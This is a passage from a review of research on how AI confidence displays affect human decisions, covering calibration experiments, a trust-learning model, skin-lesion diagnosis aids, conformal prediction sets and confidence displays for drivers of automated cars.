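Participants practised on 10 photos, answered a survey and then judged 30 more. They never learned the correct answers. In the survey, only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one correctly identified whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought the AI's confidence was appropriate, and trust in the AI did not differ detectably between the groups.

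Users had little information for judging the confidence scores except how often the AI agreed with them. People working alone were right on about 65% of the photos. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with it about half the time, whatever confidence it displayed.

The undetected miscalibration still affected how people used the AI's advice. They adopted it 40% of the time when the AI's average confidence was 60%, 57% when it was 70%, and 70% when it was 80%. The misuse rate, Li and colleagues' measure of accepting wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. The disuse rate, their measure of rejecting right advice, was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the well-calibrated one. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 points in the well-calibrated group, compared with 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in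 the underconfident group.

A ten-point shift could matter this much because people and the AI were about equally good at the task. Suppose a participant who is right 65% of the time follows the AI whenever its confidence is above 65%. If the scores are spread evenly over their range, this person will follow the underconfident AI on a third of the photos, the well-calibrated one on two thirds and the overconfident one on all of them. Real participants responded less sharply, but in the same direction. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, a ten-point error would probably have changed few decisions.

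People also had more to lose here than in the income experiments, because they and the AI apparently made different mistakes. People scored 65% without help, so a gain of 11.9 points brings them to about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%. With a misleading confidence figure, they reach only about 72%.

### Warning people about the error

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues gave participants what they called trust calibration support. Before the practice photos, participants read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation and an example. They then saw the correct answer after each of the 10 practice photos and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. They again saw no correct answers for the 30 main photos.

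This helped people recognize the error. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described its calibration correctly, although the statement had told them the answer only minutes earlier. Their decisions did not become detectably more accurate. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without support, then with it.

| Average confidence of the AI | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
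|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% → 45% | 30% → 32% | 83% → 80% | 6.5 → 7.0 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% → 59% | 28% → 29% | 73% → 73% | 11.9 → 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% → 46% | 41% → 32% | 73% → 80% | 7.2 → 8.0 |

The support led people with the overconfident AI to reject more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

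The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example was an AI with a stated confidence of 90% that is right only 70% of the time, an error of 20 points, while the error in the experiment was 10 points. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would estimate its accuracy at 60%, worse than a typical participant working alone, and could reasonably reject most of its advice. A warning with the correct size of error might have worked better, although participants had also seen the AI's real accuracy at the end of the practice.

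That explanation does not fit the underconfident AI. Its users read that it was right more often than its confidence suggested, which is a reason to trust its answers more, but their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and they did not adopt its advice significantly more often. Li and colleagues think that people may judge an AI by the social rules they apply to each other, so too much confidence comes across as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill. People who trusted the AI's confidence less also tended to trust its predictions less (a correlation of 0.65), although the predictions were equally good in every group.

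Li and colleagues tested the warning and the practice answers only together, so their separate effects are unknown. They also ran the second experiment after the first, without randomly assigning people between them, so some of the differences between the results could come from who took part. Still, it is striking that accuracy did not improve, because a careful developer might offer this kind of support with a system it knew to be overconfident.

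### Learning from experience

People in these experiments could not learn from the AI's mistakes on the main task. Many users of real systems can, because they work with the same system for months and find out at least some of the correct answers. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether experience alone can teach people to interpret a distorted confidence score.

Two hundred people each watched 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each one, they saw which colour an AI had named as the most common and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer, earning one cent for each correct judgment. The animations actually contained equal numbers of dots of each colour, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence was the only clue to when.

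Each participant worked with one of four AIs. The standard AI's confidence was typically about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident AI's was about 88% when right and 50% when wrong, and the underconfident AI's was about 50% when right and 12% when wrong. The fourth AI reversed the standard pattern, with about 27% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. For all four, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of the answers correctly.

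| AI | Accuracy of people's judgments, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence well enough to end up as accurate as those using the standard AI. People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

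The reversed AI was much harder to correct for. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or less. With the reversed AI, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Most non-learners eventually disregarded the confidence figure, and so gave up a signal they could have used to get almost every answer right.

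These results make the learning look easier than it would be with most real systems. In the distributions Li and Steyvers used, the overconfident AI was right only about a quarter of the time when it displayed 70% confidence, but about 95% of the time when it displayed 80%. Participants therefore had to learn only one rule: believe the AI from 80% upward. A more typical overconfident system might be right on 75% of its "90%" answers and 65% of its "80%" answers. It has no such cut-off, and users would learn much less about it from one trial.

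### One step of learning, in numbers

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a two-part model. The first part describes how a person turns the AI's stated confidence into a belief about its accuracy, and the second describes how that belief changes when the person sees the answer.

The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and 10% has −2.20. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then:

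log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The intercept b is the person's baseline trust. Raising it makes every answer seem more reliable, whatever the stated confidence. The slope w is the person's sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. The person ignores the stated confidence if w = 0 and treats high confidence as a bad sign if w is negative. Someone who takes the AI's confidence literally has b = 0 and w = 1.

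The person updates both numbers after every trial. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is g − v, and the updates are:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β set how strongly the person reacts. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong. This kind of rule comes from research on how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward, in which a bigger surprise also produces a bigger change.

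Participants started with a baseline trust of about 0.6 and a sensitivity of about 0.5 on average. Suppose that such a person works with the overconfident AI, which gives an answer with a confidence of 70% (log-odds 0.85). The person's estimate has log-odds of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.02, which is a probability of 74%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.74 = −0.74. In this condition the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, which gives:

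new b = 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.74 = 0.26

new w = 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.74 × 0.85 = 0.47

The next answer has a confidence of 90% and is right. The person had estimated a 78% chance that it would be right, so the surprise is +0.22. The learning rates after a right answer were 0.29 and 0.55, and the updates raise b to 0.32 and w to 0.73. The table shows how reliable the AI's answers seem to this person at each point. It also shows the model's estimates of an average participant's beliefs after 50 trials, and the AI's real accuracy, which follows from the distributions.

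| Stated confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65% | 74% | 85% |
| After a wrong answer at 70% | 57% | 66% | 78% |
| After a right answer at 90% | 58% | 72% | 87% |
| After 50 trials | 13% | 62% | 99% |
| The AI's real accuracy | 0% | 26% | 100% |

A wrong answer from the AI lowers a person's trust at every confidence level, while a right answer restores it mostly at high confidence, because it makes the person more sensitive to the confidence score. Over many trials, these changes lead people to believe the 90% answers and dismiss the 50% ones. After 50 trials, the average participant still trusts the 70% answers too much.

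In this model, confident mistakes also damage later trust more than unconfident ones. A wrong answer at 50% confidence would have lowered this person's baseline trust from 0.6 to 0.30, and one at 90% would have lowered it to 0.21, because the person expected the 90% answer to be right. The lower baseline reduces trust in answers at every confidence level, so a confident error can lead people to reject later answers they should believe.

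The model predicted 75% of participants' individual judgments, compared with 50% for guessing, but it is less informative about why some people failed with the reversed AI. Learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners after a wrong answer. However, Li and Steyvers had divided the two groups by how well they did, so a slow learning rate may describe the failure without explaining it.

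### When the answer comes late or never

Each update in this model requires both the outcome and the AI's stated confidence. A participant who gets the answer within seconds has both, but a doctor who gets a biopsy result weeks later may not remember whether the system's confidence was 70% or 90%. Without that figure, the doctor can learn only that the system is sometimes wrong. A hospital could help by displaying the original confidence beside the result. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when answers are late or missing, but they did not test this.

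Even a user with perfect memory needs many cases to detect small errors in confidence scores. Suppose a system's average confidence is 80% and it is right 70% of the time, like Li and colleagues' overconfident AI. After n cases with known answers, the standard error of its observed accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The ten-point gap reaches twice this standard error only when n reaches 84. In ten practice photos, participants could see 7 right answers where they expected 8, but chance could easily produce that difference. A user who learns the answer in one case out of ten would need about 840 cases, and by then the developer may have replaced the system with a version that has different errors.

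Users' decisions can determine which outcomes they see. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan. If an overconfident system leads the lender to grant too many loans, defaults will eventually reveal the problem. But if the system is underconfident about good applicants and the lender turns them away, nobody will learn that they would have repaid. Underconfidence can therefore last longer than overconfidence in such work.

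Unlike Li and Steyvers's participants, people at work can check the AI's answers. A radiologist can look at the scan again, and a programmer can run the code. But participants in the study by Li and colleagues could judge the photos for themselves, and about three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI did not notice that it was miscalibrated. Checking helps expose a misleading confidence score only if people are good at recognizing the AI's mistakes, and those people need the score less.

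### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that designers could help people make better decisions by displaying inaccurate probabilities. According to Fregosi and colleagues, the three researchers found that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes make its users both more accurate and more confident, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly.

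Under the prospect theory formula that Nizri and colleagues used, an inflated confidence score could lead to a better decision than an accurate one. With their parameter setting, a stated 80% feels like about 68%. Suppose a person knows they have a 75% chance of being right on a case, while the AI has an 80% chance. If the display shows 80%, the person feels it as about 68% and keeps their own answer, which is five percentage points less likely to be right. If the display shows 94%, it feels like about 84%, and the person switches to the AI's answer.

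The benefit depends on people giving the AI too little weight to begin with. Li and colleagues' overconfident AI was in effect an exaggerated version of their well-calibrated one, since both were right on 70% of the photos. The exaggeration made people adopt more advice but reduced the gain in accuracy from 11.9 points to 7.2. Li and colleagues had added ten points to the average confidence, whereas the prospect theory correction raises high probabilities and lowers low ones. That correction might do less harm, because it also gives people stronger signals of when to doubt the AI. A designer would still have to know how much a given group of users discounts the figure, and users who discount it differently would see the same display.

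Greater confidence is also a doubtful benefit for users. Li and colleagues found in 2025, using income predictions, that people's confidence in their own judgment drifts toward the AI's confidence. An AI that overstates its confidence could therefore make people too sure of themselves on cases they judge alone.

Another objection is that such scores are dishonest. A display of "94%" on answers that are right 80% of the time is false by the ordinary meaning of the number. It misleads anyone who uses the figure for something other than choosing between two answers, such as a doctor who weighs the chance of cancer against the harm of a biopsy or repeats the percentage to a patient. Li and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that well-intentioned adjustments might improve decisions, but warn that the same technique could steer people into harmful choices when the stakes are high or the provider has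 an interest in the outcome. They call for an industry standard and leave open whether regulators should forbid the technique.

A more practical difficulty is that users who see enough outcomes will learn to discount an exaggerated figure, and the benefit will fade. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over 50 trials. Users would presumably learn to read an accurate figure too, and someone who at first treats 80% as 68% could find out from experience how often an 80% figure is right. Exaggeration therefore gains little in the long run when feedback is good. It would last longest among people who rarely see outcomes and so cannot discover that the number is false.

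Telling users that the scores are exaggerated would answer the objection about honesty but might remove the benefit. When participants in Li and colleagues' study read a similar message, that their AI was overconfident, they rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

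## Skin-lesion diagnosis with one probability, several probabilities or a set of answers

In most of the experiments so far, people saw one answer from an AI and one number for its confidence. When a question has many possible answers, as diagnostic questions usually do, a system can instead give each answer its own probability, give one probability for a group of answers, or list the plausible answers without probabilities. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared several displays of the same AI's output, mostly with doctors as the users.

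### One network, several displays

Tschandl and colleagues trained a neural network to sort magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Three counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group that combined very early carcinomas with actinic keratoses, which are patches of sun-damaged skin. The other four were moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions.

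The 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology trainees and 38 general practitioners. They worked through batches of 28 images, four of each diagnosis. For each image they chose a diagnosis alone, then saw one kind of help and chose again. The help was one of the following:

- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- its probability that the lesion was malignant;
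- similar past images, four for each diagnosis;
- the share of 511 earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 11.5 to 15.2 points). The human readers' votes also raised accuracy, but the malignancy probability and the similar images did not. Participants took 16.5 seconds per case with the images, compared with 4.6 with the seven probabilities, and they looked at fewer images as they went on.

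The task favoured the full list of probabilities because participants had to name one of seven diagnoses, and a single probability of malignancy doesn't distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. Tschandl and colleagues think a probability of malignancy may still suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

Unlike the malignancy figure, the list also showed which diagnosis the network gave the highest probability. No group saw only that diagnosis and its probability, so the experiment can't show how much the other six probabilities added. Participants who changed their minds nearly always switched to the network's first choice, which suggests that it accounted for much of the list's effect. The rest of the list seems to have had some influence too. Participants who kept a different diagnosis had usually picked one that the network ranked second or third, and participants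 switched more readily when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than theirs.

With the list, the average participant was about as accurate as the network alone, which averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. When Tschandl and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities with the votes of small groups of participants, the combination was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the network and 73.7% for the groups on the same images. People and the network therefore made partly different mistakes, but individual participants benefited little from this.

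### One lesion in both displays

Suppose the network produces the probabilities in the first column below. The doctor then touches the lesion, which the network cannot do, and finds a waxy surface. If a waxy surface is five times as common in benign keratoses as in each of the other diagnoses, the doctor multiplies the 35% for benign keratosis by five and rescales the column to add up to 100%.

| Diagnosis | Network's probability | After the doctor's finding |
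|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis or early carcinoma | 40% | 17% |
| Benign keratosis | 35% | 73% |
| Melanoma | 8% | 3% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 7% | 3% |
| Mole | 6% | 3% |
| Dermatofibroma | 3% | 1% |
| Vascular lesion | 1% | under 1% |
| Any malignant diagnosis | 55% | 23% |

The single-number display would show only "55% malignant". The doctor would know that the waxy surface makes cancer less likely, but not by how much, because that depends on what makes up the other 45%. If moles had a probability of 35% and benign keratosis 6%, the same finding would lower the risk of malignancy only to 44%. The list shows the alternatives that the doctor has to distinguish using the finding.

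This calculation works only if the network hasn't already used the doctor's evidence. Tschandl and colleagues found that the network relied more on the surrounding skin when it predicted actinic keratosis, probably because sun-damaged skin surrounds these lesions. A doctor who noticed the sun damage and raised the 40% because of it would count the same evidence twice.

A single malignancy probability is more convenient for deciding whether to remove the lesion, because the doctor doesn't have to add up three probabilities. Even a 23% probability may justify a biopsy when missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary procedure. Participants who saw the malignancy probability seem to have reasoned this way without being told to. On average, they switched from benign to malignant diagnoses at a probability below 25%, rather than at 50%.

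### Experience, confidence and wrong advice

Less experienced participants gained more from the seven probabilities, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.18). The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the most experienced group 14.7%.

Tschandl and colleagues treated participants as confident when they answered faster than their own average. The list improved experts' accuracy by 13.4 points (6.3 to 20.6) when they were not confident, but made no detectable difference when they were (−0.7 points, from −6.8 to 5.4). The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they were confident.

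Tschandl and colleagues conclude that experts who feel sure should ignore the AI or not consult it. This conclusion rests on only 15 people with more than ten years' experience, and speed is an indirect measure of confidence. The interval is also consistent with a useful gain of a few points.

In a further experiment with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues made some of the advice wrong. If the network's first choice was correct, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5 points with normal advice and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered advice, and participants at every level of experience were susceptible. The altered list looked like any other, so participants could catch the error only by recognizing the lesion.

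A real system can fail like this on images unlike its training data. The network's diagnostic accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, which included kinds of lesion missing from the training data. Its softmax probabilities might not have fallen as much.

### How conformal prediction builds a list of answers

The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which works with any classifier that scores its answers. In its simplest version, the developer takes n cases with known answers that the classifier did not see in training, and gives each one a score:

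score = 1 − (the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer)

A high score means the classifier gave the right answer a low probability. To build sets that omit the right answer in at most a fraction α of cases, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. The set for a new case contains every answer for which 1 minus its probability is at most the cut-off.

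For example, suppose a developer has nine lesions with known diagnoses, and the network gave the right diagnosis these probabilities:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For sets that contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time, the cutoff is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70. The set therefore includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. For the lesion in the table, those are actinic keratosis (40%) and benign keratosis (35%). If the network gives a lesion a 92% probability of being a mole, the set contains only one answer.

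The method assumes that the new lesion is drawn in the same way as the nine. If there are no ties, its score is therefore equally likely to take any of the ten places among all ten scores. It has an 80% chance of falling in the first eight, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This argument does not require the network's probabilities to be calibrated or even good, but a poor network produces longer sets.

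Requiring more certainty also makes the sets larger. At 90%, the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.90, and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. At 95%, the cut-off would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the set has to include all seven diagnoses.

A set discards information that a doctor might want. In the example, melanoma is missing from both the 80% and 90% sets because its probability is only 8%, even though an 8% chance would justify a biopsy. The set also doesn't show whether its two diagnoses are about equally likely or one is twice as likely as the other. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is therefore "underdefined". A doctor can work out the expected harm of each action from calibrated probabilities, but to do so from a set, the doctor must first decide how to divide the probability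 among the answers.

### An average over cases, not a promise for this patient

The 90% guarantee is an average over many patients. Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients with moles and 100 with melanoma. If the sets include the right diagnosis for 855 of the patients with moles (95%) and 45 of those with melanoma (45%), they include it for 900 of the 1,000 patients. This meets the guarantee, even though the sets omit melanoma for 55 of the 100 patients who have it.

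Developers can test the sets separately for each disease if they have enough cases of it. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a conformal method designed to limit severe errors in three kinds of medical image. On skin images, the evidence supported a 5% limit overall but not for squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. None of the three settings had enough severe cases to confirm a 1% limit, even if the method had made no errors. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 such cases with no errors, and more when testing several claims at once.

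The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of held-out cases that the developer might have collected. It holds with nine cases as well as with 9,000, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases. In the example above, about one in five sets of nine lesions would give a cut-off whose true rate is below 70% instead of the intended 80%. With 1,000 lesions, the true rate would usually be within about 2.5 points of 80%.

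Sets can still be useful when the first answer is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases that the classifier got wrong. For one breast-cancer patient, the three labels in the set did not settle the tumour's level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so the patient needed another laboratory test. But the 79.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels the sets contained, since a set of every possible label would score 100%. It also doesn't show whether doctors would pick the right label from the set.

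### Experiments on prediction sets

The main experiments on how people use prediction sets tested members of the public, not doctors, on everyday tasks. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online to identify an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. Participants chose from 10 or 20 possible answers.

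In the main experiment, 450 people worked without help, with the AI's three most likely answers, or with a conformal set. Cresswell and colleagues first measured how often the top three contained the right answer, then built conformal sets to contain it equally often. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three answers on all three tasks (p = .01, .02 and .0008). On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% compared with 55.4%. The advantage was greatest when the set contained a single answer. In a further test with longer sets, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, people scored 56.9%. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

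These participants would have done better on the emotion task by copying the AI's first choice, which was right 67.2% of the time. But Cresswell and colleagues hid the AI's ranking and probabilities, so participants could identify its first choice only when the set had one answer. The experiment therefore shows that sets of varying size help more than fixed sets of three, but it does not show that they help more than one answer with a probability.

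People chose from the sets about as often as the sets were said to contain the answer. On the emotion task, the stated chance was 92%, and people chose from the set 92% of the time. On the other two tasks, the stated chances were 94% and 98%, and people chose from the set 95% and 99% of the time. These are averages, though, and people may have chosen outside the set on the wrong occasions. Participants read on screen that there was "a 92% probability" that the set contained the answer, as if the figure applied to that particular comment. Cresswell and colleagues caution that the rate may not hold for cases with large sets, where people most need to know it.

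Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with probabilities in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label photos, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no advice, the AI's top answer with its softmax score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set without scores. Each person labelled 4 ordinary photos and 12 that the researchers had altered with effects such as blur, snow and frost.

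On ordinary photos, people who saw sets were at best about as accurate as people who saw scored answers, and sometimes less accurate. Sets had some advantage on altered photos, especially when the sets were short. Two groups of photos suggest why. In one group of ordinary photos, the AI's top answer was always right, but the sets averaged about 20 labels, so people had to search them for the right one. In the hardest group of altered photos, the AI's top answer was right for 10% of photos, and its top ten answers included the right label for 20%. The sets included it for 90%, but averaged 91 labels.

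The conformal guarantee did not formally cover the altered photos because they differed from the held-out ones. The sets happened to perform well in this experiment, but they could fail if the images changed in other ways.

### Forcing people to choose from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether a system that shows people a set of answers should let them pick one outside it. Their 2,751 online participants sorted distorted photos of animals, vehicles and household objects into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI was right 84.8% of the time. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set unless it was empty. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and name any category.

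People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive cut-off. The lenient version let them overrule the AI, and they sometimes did so correctly when the set did not contain the right answer, but they more often chose wrongly when it did.

The choice of cut-off matters more when people must choose an answer from the set. A set that is too short will often exclude the right answer, and one that is too long hardly narrows the choice. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore chose the cut-off based on people's accuracy instead of fixing a rate such as 90% in advance. Their method assumes that anyone who finds the right answer in a long set would also find it in a shorter one that still contains it. One response can then provide information about many cut-offs, so testing different cut-offs requires far fewer people.

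A decision support system can raise average accuracy and still lead people to get cases wrong that they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define such cases as harm. They found a trade-off between accuracy and this harm, and they developed a way to keep the harm below a chosen rate. The trade-off would be hard to accept in a skin clinic, where a strict system whose set left out melanoma would prevent a dermatologist from recording a melanoma that they had recognized. A doctor has also examined the patient, whereas ordinary people labeling distorted photos of chairs and dogs have little information that the system lacks.

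### Recent evidence from clinicians

Recent clinical studies measure how AI changes doctors' trust or confidence more directly than they test whether that trust is justified. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. The display raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Among trainee doctors, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. We can't tell from these averages whether trust rose for good outlines and fell for bad ones.

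AI can also change doctors' confidence without changing their conclusions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology trainees read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upward, but changed their classification of the image in only 9.7%. No comparison group read the images twice without AI, so the second look may account for some of the change. If the AI caused the change in confidence, it would resemble the drift in people's confidence in the income experiment.

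A systematic review of AI support in remote consultations, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), found only one experiment, on strep throat, that directly measured clinicians' trust. Trust averaged 4.95 for a familiar paper-style scoring rule, 4.65 for an AI that displayed its performance, and 4.62 for one that showed which symptoms had contributed to the result. The AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance.

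## Detection confidence shown to drivers of automated cars

An automated car's camera system must detect objects before it can classify them, and it sometimes misses one. A doctor reading a prediction set, by contrast, knows there is a lesion to diagnose, even if the set leaves out the right diagnosis. Drivers may also be busy with something else when they need to intervene, and may have only seconds to react. The two main kinds of display researchers have tested for drivers are boxes around the objects the car has detected and a gauge of how well the car can handle current conditions.

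### How a detector produces its score

A typical detector starts with thousands of candidate boxes of various shapes and sizes across the camera image. A neural network gives each box a score for containing any object and a score for each kind of object. Many detectors multiply the object score by each kind's score, so a box with 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "pedestrian" gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as a pedestrian.

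Several candidate boxes usually cover the same object, so the detector removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If three boxes around one pedestrian score 0.72, 0.65 and 0.40, it keeps only the 0.72 box. When two people walk side by side, it can delete the box around one of them because their boxes overlap. The detector also drops every box that scores below its threshold.

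### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

The scores run from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but this process doesn't guarantee that 90% of the boxes marked 0.9 will be right. Training mainly teaches the network to score objects above background. Far more candidate boxes are empty than cover an object, so developers often give more weight to the ones with objects, which can push the scores away from the true frequencies.

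Removing duplicates can also spoil good calibration. Suppose that 100 candidate boxes score 0.8 and that 80 of them are right, so the scores are well calibrated. The 80 right boxes cover 40 pedestrians, with two boxes each, while the 20 wrong boxes have no duplicates. After the detector removes the duplicates, 40 right boxes and 20 wrong ones remain. All still score 0.8, but only 67% are right.

Developers can correct the final scores with labelled images, much as temperature scaling corrects a classifier. The errors may differ between large, near objects and small, distant ones, so Küppers and colleagues based their corrections partly on the position and size of each box. A correction that works in clear weather may still fail in snow.

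### Three boxes and a missed pedestrian

Suppose a car with a threshold of 0.5 drives down a street with four objects ahead.

| Object on the road | Highest score of any box on it | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front | 0.97 | Box, 97% |
| Cyclist | 0.88 | Box, 88% |
| Parked van | 0.64 | Box, 64% |
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind the van | 0.22 | Nothing |

The driver sees three boxes with an average confidence of 83%, and all three are correct. The only score that suggests doubt is the van's, and the van poses no danger. The detector missed a fourth object, and no number on the screen reflects this.

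Better calibration would not help with missed pedestrians, because it concerns only the boxes that the detector reports. The expected calibration error could be zero whether the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 or one in four.

A threshold of 0.2 would reveal this pedestrian but would also show more false detections. If the detector produced 100 boxes with scores between 0.2 and 0.5 along the street, and 30 of them were right, the lower threshold would add 30 real objects and 70 false ones to the display. A driver who kept seeing pedestrians that were not there might soon ignore the boxes. Police forces face a similar trade-off when they set a threshold for face searches. If all of a pedestrian's candidate boxes score close to zero, no practical threshold will reveal that pedestrian.

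A driver can notice that a pedestrian has no box by comparing the screen with the road, but a driver who is watching the road can already see the pedestrian. Someone who glances only at the screen sees three boxes with high confidence scores and may feel reassured.

Boxes also don't show how the car will respond to the objects it has detected. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 239 people watched a simulated car drive through ten intersections and could press a key to take over. Some saw boxes, without scores, around signs, cars and other moving objects. The car's failures were late, harsh stops, in which it began to brake less than 25 metres from the stop line instead of more than 60, and even perfect boxes would not have warned anyone of them.

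Trust usually dropped sharply after the first bad stop and recovered more slowly than it had grown. Liu and colleagues identified a "confident" group, who started with more trust and lost it more slowly than the "skeptical" group. A display that gives the confident group a useful warning might lead the skeptical group to stop trusting the car.

### One gauge for the whole car

A gauge of the car's general ability can warn of missed objects indirectly. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear weather and 80% in fog. It misses 20 times as many in fog, although the boxes it does draw may still have high scores. A gauge that responds to the fog can show the driver that misses have become more likely, but not where a missed pedestrian is.

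Aviation provided an early model. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots who used a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. They tested a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its ability to do its task, instead of giving operators only an overall reliability figure. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, cite an earlier publication by McGuirl and Sarter as evidence that such information improves performance.

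Kunze and colleagues report that Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) displayed an uncertain face on the dashboard in unclear situations, and that drivers kept a longer time to collision. Time to collision is the time that would pass before a crash if nobody changed speed or direction.

In the same year, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a gauge with more levels in a driving simulator with changing weather, including snow. Some participants saw seven bars that filled up as the car's confidence rose. According to Kunze and colleagues, these drivers looked away from the road and worked on other tasks for longer than drivers without the bars, yet they took over faster when they had to. Both results would make sense if drivers used the bars to judge when they could safely look away and when to look up. Such calibrated trust would give drivers free time without making them less ready to take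 over.

### Thirty-four drivers in fog

Kunze and colleagues tested a gauge in more detail, with 34 drivers in a simulator built around a Land Rover cockpit. After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, each driver spent 20 minutes in a car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. Meanwhile they searched for targets on a tablet fixed to the centre console.

One group had a dashboard gauge that showed an animated heartbeat with a number, and the other group had no gauge. The number rose linearly as visibility fell, from 50 beats per minute at about 1,000 metres to 140 at about 90 metres. The screen turned red for half a second at each increase.

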